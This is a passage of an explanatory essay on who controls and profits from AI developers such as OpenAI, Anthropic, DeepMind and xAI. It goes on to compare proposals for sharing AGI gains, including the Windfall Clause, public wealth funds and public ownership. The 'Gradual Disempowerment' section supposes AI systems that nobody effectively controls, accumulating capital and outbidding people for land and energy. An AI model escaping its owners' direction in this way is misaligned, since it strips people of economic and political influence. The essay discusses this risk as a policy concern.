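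If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats will come up each year, so an outsider who won every contest would need at least two elections to replace most of the board.

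It has been unclear for years who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older forum post, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, but loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

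If he is right, Anthropic's rules formally allow something close to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and the chief executive defeated the board. This might be a sensible protection against a terrible mistake by the trustees. But most of the people who can overrule the Trust own shares, and Anthropic excluded shareholders from the Trust to keep the trustees' judgment independent of money. The Trust is therefore a stronger check on outside investors than on the founders.

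It isn't clear who would settle a dispute over a particular model. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on a release. Executives presumably decide, and the board could overrule or dismiss them. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

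### DeepMind inside Google, xAI inside SpaceX

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, after agreeing to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had since spent years asking for more autonomy, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

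DeepMind had little bargaining power. Other parts of Alphabet provided most of its revenue and had written off more than £1 billion of its debts. To leave, it would have needed another source of computers and money on that scale. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and in 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The conditions of a sale are evidently hard to enforce once the buyer owns the laboratory.

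Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported that the company had given up this status by May 2024. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026. SpaceX's two classes of shares give Musk significant voting power, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. He therefore runs and controls a competitor to OpenAI, which he had refused to fund unless he controlled it.

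| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who receives the profit | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders, including the Foundation | Altman, or the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses four and the founders' share normally decides three | Holders of Class A and Class N shares | Executives, or a board majority |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by Google's two founders | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's executives or board |
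| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk the dominant voter | SpaceX's shareholders | Musk, or SpaceX's board |

In these histories, investors took the profit in every case but did not always gain control. Anthropic raised more than $141 billion while denying its investors control, which it could do because they were competing to buy. Denying investors votes has also become fairly normal. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in such companies have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little reason to insist on a vote.

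Founders who keep control can ignore a shareholder vote, but they still have to satisfy investors if they want more money to pay for data centres. Whether a founder, a trust or a foundation chooses the directors, the profit goes to shareholders. People who own no shares would gain from AGI only through lower prices, redistribution through taxes, or gifts.

### Life without wages

Mechanize's founders, who made the $60 trillion estimate, think most people would do very well under full automation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that it will make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but that wages are only one source of income. People also receive rent, investment returns and government payments, and all of these could grow enormously once machines multiply the economy's output.

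They expect governments to support adults whose work has become unnecessary, and point out that social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. They compare this future to the end of child labour. Farming families once needed their children's work, but stopped needing it as machines made them richer. Rich countries then outlawed child labour and built schools.

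Their main calculation is that if US output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost about $40 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of a $300 trillion economy. The United States already spends about 5% of GDP on Social Security, so the sum isn't absurd. But most federal revenue now comes from taxes on wages. If wages collapsed, revenue would keep pace with output only if Congress taxed the owners of machines much more heavily, and those owners would have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

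Barnett and colleagues reply that rich people have less political influence than most people suppose. Studies find that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and governments already take a lot from the rich through progressive taxes, which the rich would have prevented if they could. This is good evidence about democracies in which most voters work, but weaker evidence about a country where the owners of AI no longer need employees and where AI could also do the work of lobbyists, journalists and police.

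They also accept that people who own almost nothing before automation might starve, but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Most people live elsewhere, and a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to a machine would have no claim on American tax revenue. Her government might have few AI companies to tax. The argument that prosperity will be "broadly shared" therefore doesn't cover most of the people whose wages make up the lower-paid part of the $62 trillion.

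### Influence without work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the same premise that machines will replace human labour, but are much more pessimistic. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people and would collapse if they neglected them for long. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has to keep those citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. It would lose this reason to look after them if it could live on taxes from AI companies.

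Control can shift from people to AI without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and parents and employers stop investing in skills that machines will soon have. The firms that gain from automation can then spend some of their profits on influencing governments and culture to favour it, which makes it harder for voters to resist automation.

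Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich through investments or government payments but direct less and less of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Restrepo made the same exception to his finding that workers as a group would not become poorer.

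People could grow richer and still lose their influence. Suppose people direct 90% of the world's capital, while AI systems that nobody effectively controls direct the other 10%. People spend much of their income, so their capital grows by 3% a year, while the AI systems reinvest nearly all of theirs and their capital grows by 10%. After 50 years, people would have more than four times as much capital as they started with, but their share would have fallen from 90% to about 25%.

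The example requires AI systems that own themselves or whose owners can't direct them. Legal owners without control already exist. Anthropic's public shareholders have a claim on profit, but according to the prospectus they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. In their case, control rests with other people rather than with the AI systems.

The main disagreement is over whether ownership lasts when nobody needs the owner's work. Barnett and colleagues assume that people will keep their shares and their votes, and can use the votes to tax whatever they don't own. Kulveit and colleagues think that property and voting rights are secure partly because people are useful, so those rights could weaken as demand for human labour falls. "Life after work" is a plausible account of rich countries if the rights hold, but a retirement portfolio offers little protection if they don't.

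Pensioners keep their property and have considerable political power without working, which is some evidence for the optimists. But they live in states that depend on other people's work, and most voters expect to become pensioners.

Qatar, which Barnett and colleagues use as a model, supports both sides. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, and citizens receive generous benefits, including minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. But much of the money comes from natural gas, and citizens have little say over it. In 2024 Qatar abolished elections to its legislative council after holding them only once. Norway also grew rich from oil and gas but remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong before the discoveries. This suggests that rules for sharing the gains from AI are easier to establish while governments and companies still need workers.

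### The Windfall Clause

One way to do this is for companies to promise the money in advance. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. A developer would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy. The developer would give up little when it signed, because the promise would probably never apply, and it might gain goodwill from employees and governments.

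Their illustrative version works like income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. The dollar amounts here use world output in 2025.

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Part to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

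Under the high assumptions in the earlier example, the developer would make $893 billion a year and donate only about $8 billion of it. A developer that made $3 trillion would donate about $374 billion, or about $46 for each person in the world.

If ten developers made $100 billion each, they would owe nothing under the clause, even though their combined profit would be $1 trillion. The clause insures against one company capturing a large part of the world's income, but it does little for a clerk who loses a job when several developers share the profits.

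A company could also avoid paying. It might move profits into a business that hadn't signed, spend them on more data centres or persuade the beneficiaries to accept a new contract. OpenAI's cap was a stronger promise of the same kind, and OpenAI dropped it before making any profit to share. A windfall clause would be more credible if an outside body with its own lawyers could enforce it.

Handing over shares early avoids some of these problems. Anthropic has put about 847 million non-voting shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund gains from ordinary success as well as from a windfall, and nobody has to decide what counts as excessive profit. But it is Anthropic's own fund, so the public can't decide how to spend the money.

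### Public wealth funds

A government could own shares on its citizens' behalf instead. Norway's oil fund, the best-known public wealth fund, is worth about $2 trillion and owns shares in thousands of companies. The government can spend roughly 3% of the fund's value each year, which is about $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 for each Norwegian. Alaska has a smaller fund that pays residents a yearly cash dividend.

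Altman proposed an American version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash, and every adult would receive an equal part of the proceeds. He estimated that after ten years this could pay each adult about $13,500 a year.

A company worth $1.5 trillion would hand over $37.5 billion of shares in the first year, about $140 per American adult. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years and half after 27. Altman wanted to distribute the shares, which would give people money sooner but let them sell their stake. Someone who sold their shares every year to pay the rent would have none left if AGI later made them far more valuable.

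The fund's timing matters because share prices already reflect expected profits. A government that bought Anthropic's shares at $83 would make an unusual gain only if the company did better than investors expected, and could lose heavily if it did worse. A tax paid in shares saves the government from having to buy them but lowers the value of other shareholders' holdings. Norway's fund was easier to start because the state already had a legal right to much of the income from the country's oil.

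Public funds can also create a conflict of interest. A government that relied on AI profits to pay pensions would be less willing to block a dangerous release, break up a monopoly or tighten safety rules. Investing the fund across the whole economy would reduce this problem, though less if AI companies came to dominate it.

A fund would do more to address concerns about income than about influence. If it held Class A shares in Anthropic, citizens would receive any dividends the company paid, but the founders and the Trust would still choose the directors. Governments sometimes accept this kind of limit, as the United States did in 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and agreed not to take a seat on the board.

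### Public ownership

Many AI researchers support public ownership of AGI. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Some 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned even if private companies developed it, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

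The survey shows that many researchers are uneasy about private control of AGI, but it doesn't show that they agree on an alternative. People chose whether to respond, and academics have less to lose from public ownership than employees who hold shares in AI companies. "Publicly owned" could also mean a national company, an international body or free access to the model, which would have very different effects. For example, anyone could use a freely available AGI, but no government could stop its release.

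To create a national company, the government would buy the developer, appoint its directors, keep its profit and decide on releases. The US Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, so buying Anthropic at its offering price would cost about $1.5 trillion. As with a wealth fund, the public would gain financially only if the company turned out to be worth more than that. The stronger argument for buying it is that control would pass from founders whom nobody outside Anthropic can remove from their controlling share to a government that voters can remove.

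A government that owned AGI might depend less on its voters. It could earn its revenue from machines and use them to watch or police its citizens, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Dividing control among a company, a regulator and the courts might be safer than giving it all to one of them. National ownership would also do little for other countries, and international ownership would require the United States and China to give up an advantage that both want.

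These proposals would affect the incentive to build AGI very differently. In the earlier example, an investor could justify spending $48 billion on a developer, and all but $1 billion of that came from a small chance of enormous profits. The Windfall Clause would take less than 1% of those profits, so it would hardly change the decision. If investors instead expected the government to seize any successful developer without compensation, they could justify spending only about $1 billion. People who want AGI soon would see that as a serious drawback, while Aguirre, who wants to prevent AGI, might see it as an advantage.
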